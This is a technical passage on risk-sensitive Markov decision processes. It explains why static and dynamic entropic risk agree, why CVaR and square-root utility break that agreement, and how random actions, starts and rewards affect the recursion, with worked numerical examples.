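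Liang and Luo (2024), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, explain such choices with the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is weaker than the tower property. Under this axiom, an agent who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after both are mixed with the same third gamble at the same odds. Here the third gamble is whatever follows B. The agent prefers the sure 1 to the gamble at A, so she also prefers a half chance of the sure 1 to a half chance of the gamble when the other half leads to B. Adding the first reward of 1 to every outcome doesn't change this preference, because of shift additivity. Liang and Luo show that the tower property implies independence, and use independence to prove that the later part of an optimal policy is optimal for the remaining problem.

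### The multiplicative form

The recursion becomes simpler without the logarithm. Define W_h(s) = exp(β V_h(s)). Multiplying the dynamic recursion by β and taking the exponential gives, for a = π_h(s),

W_h(s) = exp(β r_h(s, a)) Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) W_{h+1}(s'), with W_{H+1}(s) = 1.

Howard and Matheson's original recursion has this form. It is linear, because each W_h(s) is a weighted sum of the next step's values, with weights that do not depend on those values. In the example:

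| State | Reward | V | W = exp(−V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| last state after A, low | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| last state after A, high | 4 | 4 | 0.0183 |
| last state after B | 1 | 1 | 0.3679 |
| A | 0 | 0.675 | 0.5092 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.0498 |
| start | 1 | 2.275 | 0.1028 |

The last entry is exp(−1) × (½ × 0.5092 + ½ × 0.0498) ≈ 0.1028, the same number as the average over trajectories in the static calculation.

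The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* collect the weights in what they call the disutility matrix. For a fixed policy, its entry for moving from s to s' is

M_h(s, s') = exp(β r_h(s, π_h(s))) P(s' | s, π_h(s)).

M_h is the transition matrix at step h with each row multiplied by exp(β times the reward), so its rows need not sum to one. Then W₁ = M₁ M₂ … M_H 1, where the final 1 is a column of ones.

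This formula gives a second proof of the theorem. Multiplying out the matrices produces one term for each trajectory, equal to the product of its transition probabilities and the factors exp(βr₁), exp(βr₂), …, exp(βr_H). Since R is the sum of the rewards, these factors multiply to exp(βR), and the terms add up to E[exp(βR)], the expectation in the static definition. The dynamic definition multiplies the matrices from right to left, which gives the same sum by the distributive law but calculates each ending shared by several trajectories only once.

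Liang and Luo describe the same linearity in terms of distributions. The return from the starting state is an equal mixture of the returns from A and B, with 1 added to every outcome. The expected exponential utility of a mixture is the same mixture of the expected utilities of its parts, so a single number per state is enough. Their algorithms instead keep the whole distribution of returns for each state. Without approximation, this takes much more computation and memory, because with S states at each step, the distribution at the start can have on the order of S^(H−1) distinct values.

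For negative β, the exponential reverses the ranking, so the best action is the one that makes W smallest:

W⋆_h(s) = min over a of { exp(β r_h(s, a)) Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) W⋆_{h+1}(s') }.

For positive β, the minimum becomes a maximum. The multiplicative form can fail on a computer. At β = −1, a return of 750 gives exp(−750), which double precision rounds to zero. Programs can avoid this by storing V instead of W and factoring out the largest exponential before taking each logarithm.

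### One adversary for the whole path

Another explanation for the agreement uses the adversary from the introduction, who shifts the probabilities against a risk-averse agent and compensates her with 1/|β| for each unit of relative entropy.

In the static definition, X is the return of the whole trajectory. The adversary chooses one distorted law for complete trajectories, and a penalty that depends on the relative entropy between the distorted law and the true one is added to the agent's value. In the dynamic definition, the adversary acts at every step. When the agent takes action a in state s, the adversary chooses a distorted law q for the next state only, and the penalty depends on KL(q, P(· | s, a)). The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses this one-step formula to show that the recursion for an agent who guards against errors in her model becomes the risk-sensitive recursion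 when the penalty is relative entropy.

The adversary who distorts the whole path might seem more powerful, because that adversary can coordinate the distortions at different steps. The chain rule for relative entropy shows that this gives no advantage. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities, so the logarithm of Q/P for the whole trajectory is the sum of the logarithms for the separate transitions. Averaging under Q gives

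KL(Q, P) = Σ_h E_Q[ KL(Q_h, P(· | s_h, a_h)) ],

where Q_h is the law of the next state under Q, given the past. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* gives the rule for a Markov chain one step at a time: the relative entropy of n steps equals the relative entropy of the first n − 1 steps plus the expected relative entropy of the last transition.

With this rule, the static adversary's objective becomes

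E_Q[ Σ_h ( r_h + KL(Q_h, P(· | s_h, a_h)) / |β| ) ].

This is an ordinary expected sum of per-step amounts, so the adversary faces a decision process with no risk sensitivity at all. The adversary's "action" at each step is the law of the next state, and the aim is to make the expected total as small as possible. The ordinary Bellman equation solves this problem:

V_h(s) = r_h(s, a) + min over q of { E_q[V_{h+1}(s')] + KL(q, P(· | s, a)) / |β| }.

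The minimum is ρ_β(V_{h+1}(s')), so this is the dynamic recursion. Letting the distortion depend on the whole past would not help the adversary, because the future amounts depend only on the current state.

*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equivalence for an agent who minimises costs and chooses her policy at the same time. The best one-step distortion is the tilted law from the introduction, with the next state's value V_{h+1}(s') as the random amount.

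In the A/B example, the adversary at the start raises the chance of A from 0.5 to 0.911. At A, the adversary raises the chance of getting 0 from 0.5 to 0.982. Multiplying these gives the distorted probability of each trajectory:

| Route | True probability | Step-by-step distortion | Distorted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then 0 | 0.25 | 0.911 × 0.982 | 0.895 |
| A, then 4 | 0.25 | 0.911 × 0.018 | 0.016 |
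| B, then 1 | 0.5 | 0.089 × 1 | 0.089 |

An adversary who directly distorts the probabilities of whole paths multiplies each true probability by exp(−R) and divides by 0.1028, which gives the same last column. The match is exact because only one law attains the minimum. *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains* (2026) states this uniqueness for bounded quantities on very general spaces, so it doesn't require finitely many states.

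The compensation also matches. The distortion at the start adds 0.393. The distortion at A adds 0.603 when the process reaches A, which happens with probability 0.911 under the distorted law, so it contributes 0.549 on average. The total is 0.942, which equals the relative entropy between the two trajectory laws. The mean return under the distorted law is 1.333, and adding 0.942 gives 2.275.

In this game, the theorem's conditions of a fixed start, a deterministic policy and known rewards leave the transitions as the only source of chance, so an adversary who distorts the whole path can change only what the one-step adversaries can also change. The theorem also requires a single β, which means relative entropy is penalized at the same rate at every step, so the separate penalties add up to one penalty on the whole path. For positive β, the same argument applies to the benefactor, with a maximum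 in place of the minimum and the penalty subtracted.

The adversary's distortion depends on V_{h+1}, so it usually changes from step to step even when the true transition probabilities don't. As a result, no single distorted transition matrix attains the optimum over a finite number of steps, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* notes.

Acciaio and Penner show that the link between additive penalties and time consistency extends beyond entropic risk. Every convex risk measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition has a formula like the adversary's, with its own penalty in place of relative entropy. They prove that a sequence of such measures is time-consistent exactly when the penalty for the whole period equals the penalty up to any intermediate time plus the expected penalty after it. For entropic risk with a constant β, this is the chain rule.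 They also show that under a time-consistent measure, a law that is worst for the agent at the start remains worst when she reassesses later. In the example, an adversary who plans again at A would still choose 0.982.

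## Why does the agreement hold only for exponential utility?

The proof that the two definitions agree uses two properties of entropic risk. Shift additivity lets us move the current reward inside the risk measure, and the tower property lets us combine the risk of the next transition with the risk of everything after it. Many other criteria have one of these properties, but very few have both.

### Square-root utility lacks shift additivity

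Take an agent with the utility function u(x) = √x. Her certainty equivalent for a gamble X is u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) = (E[√X])². She receives a sure 1, and then 0 or 4 with equal probability. Her return is 1 or 5, so the static value is

(½√1 + ½√5)² ≈ 2.618.

The dynamic definition first values the gamble alone, at (½√0 + ½√4)² = 1, and then adds the sure 1, which gives 2.

An agent with square-root utility minds the same gamble less when she is richer. The gamble between 0 and 4 is worth 1 to her if she has nothing and 1.618 if she already has 1. The recursion always values it as if she had nothing.

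This can lead to a worse decision. Suppose she may swap the gamble for a sure 1.2. Under the recursion she takes the sure amount, because 1.2 is more than 1, and her total is 2.2. Under the static definition the gamble is better, because 2.618 is more than 2.2.

The tower property holds for any increasing u, so it does not cause the disagreement. The outer u cancels the inner u⁻¹, just as the exponential cancels the logarithm in entropic risk. If the agent received the whole 1 or 5 at the end, applying the certainty equivalent step by step would give 2.618.

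The example confirms that the equality of Zhang and colleagues does not hold for every increasing utility function if the recursion adds each reward outside the certainty equivalent. It holds for every such function when all the reward arrives at the last step, because then no reward has to be moved inside the certainty equivalent.

### CVaR lacks the tower property

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Bank regulators use it, and it is easier to explain than a risk parameter.

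Let α be 50%. The process moves to A or B with equal probability. From A the agent gets 0 or 10, and from B it gets 4 or 6, each with equal probability. The four returns are equally likely, and the worst half consists of 0 and 4, so the static CVaR is their mean, 2. The nested version applies CVaR at every step. A is worth 0 and B is worth 4, and the worst half of those two values is 0, so the nested CVaR is 0.

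CVaR at 50%, the mean of the worst half of outcomes, satisfies shift additivity because adding a sure amount to every outcome raises that mean by the same amount. It fails the tower property because taking the worst half twice leaves only the worst quarter. The gap between the static and nested values widens with the number of steps. If an agent flips ten fair coins in sequence and receives a reward of 1 for each head, its mean return is 5 and its static CVaR is 3.77. Its nested CVaR is 0, the return from ten tails in a row, which has a probability of about one in a thousand.

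CVaR can also rank the same two choices differently when other branches are included. Suppose the agent at A can take a sure 1 instead of the gamble between 0 and 10. At A she prefers the sure 1, because the gamble has a CVaR of 0. From the start, however, taking the sure 1 makes the four returns 1, 1, 4 and 6, with a CVaR of 1, while the gamble gives a CVaR of 2. She therefore plans to gamble, but takes the sure 1 if she reaches A.

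| Criterion | Shift additivity | Tower property | Static equals dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean | yes | yes | yes |
| entropic risk | yes | yes | yes |
| worst case | yes | yes | yes |
| square-root certainty equivalent | no | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | no | no |
| mean minus a multiple of variance | yes | no | no |

The example contradicts a remark in the survey by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz. They study optimized certainty equivalents, a class of criteria of the form

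S(X) = max over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] },

where the agent consumes η now and values what remains with a concave utility function u. Entropic risk and CVaR both belong to this class. They state that without discounting the static and recursive problems are equivalent for the whole class, and derive this from shift additivity and the fact that a sure amount is worth itself. CVaR has both properties, yet its two values here are 2 and 0. The argument also needs the tower property.

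### Why no other criterion has both properties

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that entropic risk is essentially the only criterion for which the two definitions agree. They measure risk as required capital. Translated into values, their assumptions are:

- a higher payoff is never worth less, zero is worth zero, and the value is shift additive;
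- the value at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the payoff (law invariance);
- the value at the start of a payoff equals the value at the start of what the payoff will be worth later (time consistency);
- any positive chance of a loss, with no chance of a gain, has a negative value (relevance).

They also assume that a new, independent, continuous random draw arrives at every step, so that the model contains every gamble the proof needs. Under these assumptions, the value must be either ρ_β for some finite β, where ρ_0 is the mean, or the worst possible outcome, which is the limit of ρ_β as β goes to minus infinity.

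The opposite limit, which values a gamble at its best possible outcome, meets every condition except relevance. It gives a value of zero to a 99% chance of losing 100, because the agent might lose nothing.

A static value is law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the distribution of the return, while a dynamic value is time-consistent by construction. A shift-additive criterion for which the two always agree must have both properties, so by the theorem it must be in the entropic family or one of its limits. This also corrects the survey's remark, since among optimized certainty equivalents the equivalence holds only for the mean, risk-averse entropic risk and the worst case.

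In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) give a short four-step proof that needs only two periods.

The first step of the proof is to show that if a gamble Y is independent of tomorrow's news, its value tomorrow cannot depend on that news. Suppose Y were worth more after one piece of news than after another, equally likely one. One contract could then pay Y minus a constant after the first piece of news, and another could pay the same amount after the second, with both paying nothing otherwise. The two contracts would have the same distribution but different values today, which contradicts law invariance.

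It follows that replacing each branch of a compound gamble with a sure amount of the same value does not change the value of the whole gamble. This is the tower property for distributions.

A classical theorem on averages, due to Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti, then shows that the value must be u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for some continuous, increasing u, except when the value is the worst-case outcome, which needs a separate argument. Square-root utility is still allowed at this stage. Kupper and Schachermayer prove a similar result without assuming shift additivity. Under some continuity conditions, the time-consistent and law-invariant criteria are exactly the certainty equivalents of expected utility.

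The last step uses shift additivity to determine u. Adding m to every outcome must add m to the certainty equivalent, and this is possible for all gambles only if the shift acts on utility as a straight line:

u(x + m) = a(m) u(x) + b(m).

Shifting by m and then by n is the same as shifting by m + n, so a(m + n) = a(m) a(n). The only continuous solutions are a(m) = exp(βm). The utility u is linear if β is zero and otherwise exponential, up to a scale factor and an added constant. Square-root utility is ruled out because √(x + 1) is not a straight-line function of √x.

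Kupper and Schachermayer's original proof uses a random walk instead. They take a fair bet of plus or minus ε and add a small sure amount that makes it worth exactly zero to the agent. Some entropic risk measure also values this adjusted bet at zero. A walk made of such bets is therefore worth its starting point under both criteria, even if the agent stops it at a random time. With a suitable stopping rule, the end of the walk can approximate any payoff. For example, to approximate a payoff of x₁ or x₂, the walk starts between the two numbers and stops when it comes close to either. As ε shrinks, the approximation becomes exact, so the two criteria agree on every payoff.

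### The role of timing

Beiglböck and colleagues point out that the theorem leaves only the entropic family in large part because it assumes law invariance, which makes the value independent of when the agent learns the outcome. Researchers often attribute the result to time consistency alone.

Consider a payoff of 10 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. If the agent learns the result all at once, the nested CVaR at 50% is 5, because the worst half of outcomes contains 0 and 10 in equal parts. Now suppose the agent learns it in two stages. If a first coin lands heads, the payoff is 10, and if it lands tails, a second coin decides between 10 and 0. The position after tails has a CVaR of 0, so the nested CVaR of the whole is also 0, even though the payoff has the same distribution as before. Entropic risk at β = −0.1 is 6.43 in both cases.

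Nested CVaR is time-consistent, but the theorem does not cover it because its value depends on when information arrives. Beiglböck and colleagues replace law invariance with a weaker condition that lets the value depend on both the payoff's distribution and how information about the payoff arrives. Given relevance and a mild continuity condition, the time-consistent criteria are then exactly those that work backwards, applying a law-invariant measure at each step, possibly a different one each time. Many dynamic criteria fit this description, but those outside the entropic family are not equal to a static criterion.

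Weakening time consistency also enlarges the family. Kupper and Schachermayer cite a result by Stefan Weber that a weaker form of consistency, combined with law invariance and convexity, leads to shortfall risk measures, which set capital so that the expected value of a loss function stays within a limit. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) shows that under full time consistency, the dynamic versions of these measures can use only a one-parameter family of loss functions.

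### What dynamic programming can optimise

The uniqueness theorem concerns the value of payoffs, but an agent's main goal is to find a good policy. The agent might be able to find one without a tower property, for example by using distributional reinforcement learning. Algorithms of this kind, such as Liang and Luo's, keep the whole distribution of returns for every state.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, show that storing the full return distribution does not help with exact optimisation. They study processes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Their idealised algorithm works backwards, stores the exact return distribution of every action, and picks the action whose distribution scores highest under the chosen criterion. They ask for which criteria this algorithm finds an optimal policy in every such process.

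Such a criterion must satisfy two conditions. The first, the independence axiom from the previous section, is that mixing two distributions with the same third one does not reverse their ranking. The second, translation, is that adding the same sure amount to both does not reverse it either. If a criterion violates either condition, the proof builds a small process in which the algorithm fails, as in the examples above. CVaR ranks a sure 1 above the gamble at A but reverses the ranking once B is part of the mixture. Square-root utility ranks a sure 1.2 above the gamble but reverses this ranking when the agent adds 1 to both.

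Independence and continuity together imply, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, that the criterion ranks distributions by E[f(X)] for some function f. The translation condition then restricts f. Let φ(h) be the sure amount that is as good as an even chance of 0 or h. Adding x to everything must preserve this indifference, so for every x

½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)).

Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives φ′(0) = ½ and

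f″(x) = 4 φ″(0) f′(x).

The ratio f″/f′ is therefore a constant, the risk parameter β. If β is zero, f is linear, and otherwise f is exponential. Any other continuous criterion that the algorithm can always optimise must produce the same ranking as one of these.

The theorem assumes that a small change in the distribution causes only a small change in the criterion. Changes in the distribution are measured by the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Quantiles, such as the median, lack this continuity, but they are ruled out anyway because they violate independence.

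Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than optimising one. Without discounting, a recursion can compute the mean and second moment of the return, and hence the variance, but it cannot find the policy with the best mean-variance score. For CVaR, one can approximate the return distribution with N equally weighted points at each step. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to the square of the number of steps divided by N. In a test on a chain of 70 states with N = 1000, the error followed this pattern, with a smaller constant than in the bound.

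### Tracking the risk level

These results rule out a recursion on the original states that applies the same criterion at every step, but not a recursion with extra information in the state. One popular idea is to add the risk level α to the state and let it change from step to step.

For a fixed policy, this works for CVaR. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give a simple proof of a formula by Pflug and Pichler. If the next state is s with probability p_s, then

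CVaR_α(X) = min over ζ of Σ_s ζ_s CVaR_{α_s}(X | s), where α_s = α ζ_s / p_s.

The weights ζ_s are non-negative and add up to one, and no α_s may exceed 1. One can again picture an adversary, who chooses the weight on each next state. The more weight a state gets, the larger the share of its outcomes the adversary must include. In the A/B example, the worst choice for the agent is a weight of ½ on each state. The risk level is then 50% in both, and the formula gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, the static value. Nested CVaR misses this value because it takes the worst half again at the start instead of this average.

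Chow and colleagues (2015) turned the formula into an optimisation method. For every state and risk level, their recursion picks the best action and stores the resulting value on a grid of risk levels. Hau and colleagues show that refining the grid does not make the method optimal, although many papers had used it on the assumption that it would.

Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and α = 50%. In the first state, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, it always gets 10. If it takes the sure 0, the worst half of its returns are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is −14. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

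The recursion is too optimistic because it lets the agent choose her action after the adversary has chosen the weights, whereas a real policy must commit to one action for all weights. When the adversary puts more than 0.6 of the weight on the first state, the risk level there is above 60%, and the gamble is the better choice. With less weight, the sure 0 is better. The adversary's best reply to an agent who chooses second is a weight of exactly 0.6, at which the two actions tie. If the program breaks the tie in favour of the gamble, the agent ends up with −14 instead of 0. These numbers are exact, so a finer grid would not remove the error.

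The true problem is to maximize, over policies, the minimum over weights. The method swaps the maximum and the minimum, which can raise the value but never lower it. Hau and colleagues suspect that the error went unnoticed for years because the formula is correct for any fixed policy. The error affects algorithms in several papers, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

The same idea does work for value at risk (VaR), the largest number z such that the return falls below z with probability at most α. In the A/B example with the gamble at A, VaR at 50% is 6. The agent can treat α as the allowed probability of missing a target. She divides this allowance among the next states, then picks the action in each state that achieves the highest target within its share. Both steps are maximisations, so their order doesn't matter and the recursion is exact. Hau and colleagues also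 correct an earlier version, which contained technical errors about the lower and upper ends of the range when a quantile is not unique. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, for example, every number from 0 to 1 is a median.

CVaR also has an exact method, with a different addition to the state. As an optimized certainty equivalent, it can take the form

CVaR_α(X) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − X, 0)] / α }.

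For each fixed η, the agent minimises the expected amount by which her return falls below η, which is an ordinary expected-utility problem once the state includes the reward collected so far. She then picks the best η. Hau and colleagues' findings do not affect this method, but it requires much more computation because the running total adds a continuous dimension to the state.

### Reaching tail measures through entropic risk

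Entropic value at risk (EVaR), the lowest mean under a fixed limit on relative entropy, avoids this cost. With a limit of log(1/α) and β negative, the formula from the introduction becomes

EVaR_α(X) = max over β of { ρ_β(X) − log(1/α) / |β| }.

The CVaR adversary may instead multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. Every distortion within this limit has relative entropy of at most log(1/α), so EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α, and CVaR is never higher than VaR.

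EVaR has no reliable recursion on the risk level either. Hau and colleagues show that a formula published by Ni and Lai (2022) overestimates EVaR even for a process with a single action, where there is nothing to optimise. The adversary has a fixed total of relative entropy for the whole path and may divide it among the next states in any way, but the formula prescribes one division. The correct formula, derived by Hau and colleagues, takes the minimum over all divisions. It works for a fixed policy but fails for optimisation, for the same reason as the CVaR recursion.

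The definition with β leads to a simple method instead. The agent maximizes over both policies and β, and she can do so in either order. She can therefore fix β, find the best policy for ρ_β with the ordinary entropic recursion, subtract log(1/α)/|β| from its value, and repeat for other values of β. The policy with the highest score is optimal for EVaR, up to the error from the spacing of the β values. Since α only enters through the subtraction, the same entropic solutions work for every α.

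In the A/B example with α = 50%, let the agent at A choose again between the sure 1 and the gamble between 0 and 10:

| β | Best choice at A | Best ρ_β | log 2 / \|β\| | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | gamble | 4.36 | 6.93 | −2.57 |
| −0.2 | gamble | 3.76 | 3.47 | 0.29 |
| −0.4 | gamble | 2.79 | 1.73 | 1.06 |
| −0.8 | sure 1 | 1.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| −1.6 | sure 1 | 1.43 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

The highest score is about 1.06, near β = −0.42, so the best policy for EVaR is to gamble. As β becomes more negative, the score falls to 0.89 near β = −0.69, where the best choice changes, and then rises towards 1. A search that only moves uphill could follow this rise and miss the maximum, so the agent has to search the whole range of β.

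The gamble is also the best choice for CVaR, with a value of 2, and for VaR, with a value of 6. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) approximate the best policies for VaR and CVaR by choosing from the finite list of policies that are optimal for entropic risk at some β. The policy that maximises EVaR has a CVaR and a VaR at least as high as its EVaR.

The approximation can miss the true optimum because the entropic recursion does not depend on the reward collected so far. Suppose a fair coin flip sends the agent through a state that pays 0 or one that pays 10, and both lead to a state M. There the agent chooses between a sure 2 and an even chance of 0 or 6. The entropic recursion makes the same choice at M in both cases. With α = 75%, always taking the sure 2 and always gambling both have a CVaR of 5.33. The best policy gambles after a 0 and takes the sure 2 after a 10, which raises the CVaR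 to 6.

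## What if actions, rewards or the starting state are random?

The proof that the two definitions agree assumes a deterministic policy, a fixed starting state and known rewards, so only the transitions are random. Learning algorithms often break all three assumptions by trying out random actions, starting each run in a random state and receiving noisy rewards.

Let β = −1, and let a fair coin decide whether the agent gets 0 or 2. The mean is 1, and the entropic risk is −log(½ + ½ exp(−2)) ≈ 0.566. The static value is 0.566 wherever the coin enters the problem, because it depends only on the distribution of the return. The usual recursion gives different answers:

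| What the coin decides | Dynamic value | Static value |
|---|---|---|
| the next state, worth 0 or 2 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| the agent's action | 1 | 0.566 |
| the starting state, if the modeller averages the values of the starting states | 1 | 0.566 |
| the reward, if the modeller replaces it with its mean | 1 | 0.566 |

### Random actions

The usual recursion takes a plain average of Q_h(s, a) over the policy's actions, where the static definition takes the entropic risk. Jensen's inequality gives the sign of the difference. For either sign of β, exp(βx) is a convex function of x, so the average of exp(βQ) is at least exp(β × the average of Q). Taking logarithms and dividing by β keeps the direction of the inequality when β is positive and reverses it when β is negative:

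ρ_β(Q) ≤ E[Q] for β < 0, and ρ_β(Q) ≥ E[Q] for β > 0.

The same holds over many steps. Suppose β is negative and the dynamic value is at least the static value in every state at step h + 1. Since entropic risk is monotone, the dynamic Q-values at step h are at least the static ones. Averaging them instead of taking their entropic risk can only raise the result, so the dynamic value is at least the static value at step h too. The dynamic value is therefore too high for the static objective when the agent is risk-averse, and too low when it is risk-seeking. At β = +1, the coin's static value is 1.434, while its dynamic value is still 1.

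Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on exponential averages, limits the gap. If the Q-values of the actions the policy uses in any one state differ by at most Δ, each step adds at most |β|Δ²/8 to the gap. For the coin, this limit is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.434. The gap can grow in proportion to the number of steps. For example, ten such flips in a row have a dynamic value of 10 and a static value of 5.66.

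To repair the recursion, apply ρ_β to the actions as well, as Thoppe and colleagues do in the equation given earlier. Both Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, and Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, use the same form. It equals the static value for every policy, random or not. In the multiplicative form, the weight for moving from s to s' becomes

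M_h(s, s') = Σ_a π_h(a | s) exp(β r_h(s, a)) P(s' | s, a),

and multiplying out the matrices again gives one term for each trajectory, which now includes the probabilities of its actions.

### Random starting states

If the process starts in state s with probability μ(s), the static value of the whole problem is ρ_β(V₁(s₁)) = (1/β) log Σ_s μ(s) exp(β V₁(s)). Sinha and colleagues end their recursion with this formula. The plain average Σ_s μ(s) V₁(s) is higher than this value for negative β and lower for positive β, again by Jensen's inequality.

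Both formulas give the same best policy if the agent sees the starting state before she acts. Each formula increases with the value of every starting state, so the best policy maximises each V₁(s) separately. The choice of formula matters when the agent must make the same decision for several starting states. Suppose two starting states are equally likely and the agent cannot tell them apart. One action pays 2 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another pays 0.9 in both. At β = −1, the plain average is higher for the risky action (1 against 0.9), while the entropic risk is higher for the safe one (0.9 against 0.566). Both policies are deterministic, so the disagreement comes only from the random start.

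### Random rewards

When the reward is random given the state and action, the static value is the entropic risk of the sum of the reward and the next state's value, as an earlier example showed. If the reward noise is independent of the next state, this splits into ρ_β(r) + ρ_β(V_{h+1}(s')). We can then replace the random reward with the known number ρ_β(r), and the agreement theorem applies again.

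Replacing a random reward with its mean is a more serious error than averaging over actions, because it can change the best policy even for an agent who sees everything. *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) gives an example with three actions. "Down" always gives a reward of 1, "left" gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, and "right" gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. In the convention used here, down is best for β below about −0.61, left is best between that and about 0.19, and right is best above that. The mean rewards are 1, 2 and 1, so a recursion that used them would choose left at every β.

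### Which odds can the adversary change?

We can explain all three gaps using the adversary from the introduction, who distorts probabilities and compensates a risk-averse agent for each unit of relative entropy. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the first state's probability, the policy's action probabilities, the reward probabilities and the transition probabilities. By the chain rule, the relative entropy of a distorted trajectory distribution is the relative entropy for the first state plus the expected relative entropies for each later action, reward and transition.

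The static adversary can distort the policy's action probabilities, the reward noise and the distribution of starting states. Averaging over actions, using mean rewards or averaging over starting states removes the corresponding option. The adversary can then do less harm, so the value rises. For positive β, a benefactor instead shifts the odds in the agent's favour. The same changes limit the benefactor, so the value falls.

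For the coin at β = −1, the adversary raises the chance of getting 0 from 0.5 to 0.881. This lowers the mean to 0.238 and adds a compensation of 0.328, for a total of 0.566. If the adversary cannot change the coin's odds, the total is 1.

Granados and colleagues use a restricted distortion of this kind. Their variational method optimises a bound on the entropic objective. It tilts the reward and transition laws but leaves the policy and the law of the first state unchanged. The bound is exact only if the tilted law is optimal for the whole trajectory. If the policy or the starting state is random, the optimal law would tilt that too, so the method instead computes the dynamic value, which takes ordinary averages over actions and starting states.

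The same difference appears in the gradient of the static objective with respect to the policy. Granados and Pacheco show that for a random policy, this gradient weights states by how often the process visits them when the adversary has tilted both the transitions and the policy. For a deterministic policy, only the transitions need tilting, because the actions aren't random.

### Why the best policy is the same

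Suppose the problem has finitely many states, actions and steps, no discounting and known rewards, and the agent may choose any probabilities in any state. As noted earlier, both definitions then share a deterministic optimal policy, because randomising never helps under either. Linearity in the action probabilities gives a proof. Working backwards, suppose that both have the same optimal value V⋆_{h+1}(s') in every state at step h + 1, as they do after the last step, where every value is zero. Define

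Q⋆_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + ρ_β(V⋆_{h+1}(s')).

Both recursions are monotone, so the agent should continue optimally whatever she does at step h. It remains to choose the probabilities π(a | s). The dynamic definition scores them by

Σ_a π(a | s) Q⋆_h(s, a),

and the static definition by (1/β) log of

Σ_a π(a | s) exp(β Q⋆_h(s, a)).

Both sums are linear in the action probabilities, so each reaches its largest and smallest values when a single action has probability one. Under the dynamic definition, the optimal policy maximizes the sum. Under the static definition, it maximizes the sum if β is positive and minimizes it if β is negative. In every case, choosing the action with the largest Q⋆ is optimal, so the optimal value at step h is max_a Q⋆_h(s, a) under both definitions.

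A random policy can also be optimal, but only if it mixes actions that tie for the largest Q⋆. Because those actions have equal values, choosing among them at random adds no risk, and the definitions agree on that policy too. Remembering the past doesn't help either, since Q⋆ depends only on the state and the step. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) shows that for risk-averse agents over a finite horizon, some deterministic policy that looks only at the state and the step does as well as any random policy that uses the whole history.

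The argument does not require linearity. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) shows that deterministic actions suffice whenever a mixture of two distributions never scores better than both of them. Spectral risk measures, including CVaR, meet this condition.

Under some other risk measures, a random policy can be strictly better than any deterministic one. This can happen when the adversary must choose its distortion before seeing the agent's action. Suppose a coin lands heads with some unknown probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and the agent scores a plan by its lowest possible mean. A bet that pays 2 on heads scores 0.4, and so does a bet that pays 2 on tails. If she picks between the bets by flipping a separate fair coin, her mean is 1 whatever the unknown probability is. In the entropic recursion, the adversary distorts the transition after seeing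 the action, so randomizing the action gains nothing.

### States the agent cannot tell apart

The proof assumes that the agent can choose its action probabilities in each state separately. This assumption fails if one parameter affects the probabilities in several states, as in a neural network, or if the agent cannot tell some states apart.

Game theorists illustrate this with an absent-minded driver who passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving on past both pays 1. Her policy is a single number p, the probability of driving on at an exit. Since the road involves no chance, the dynamic value, which averages over actions, is just the mean return:

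4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The static value at β = −1 requires the smallest value of

(1 − p) + p(1 − p) exp(−4) + p² exp(−1),

which is at p = 1. The driver then never exits and gets 1 for sure. The policy p = 2/3 has a static value of only 0.69. The definitions therefore recommend different policies, although they agree about every deterministic one.

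A shared parameter also affects which policy a learning algorithm reaches. In *Particle Value Functions*, Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017) study an agent who chooses twice between staying and leaving, with the same probability p of staying each time. The mean return, (3/2)p² − 2p + 1, peaks at 1 when p = 0 and at ½ when p = 1. An algorithm that starts with p above 2/3 and moves uphill ends at the lower peak. They show that under the static objective, the range of starting points that lead to the better peak grows with β until it covers the whole interval.

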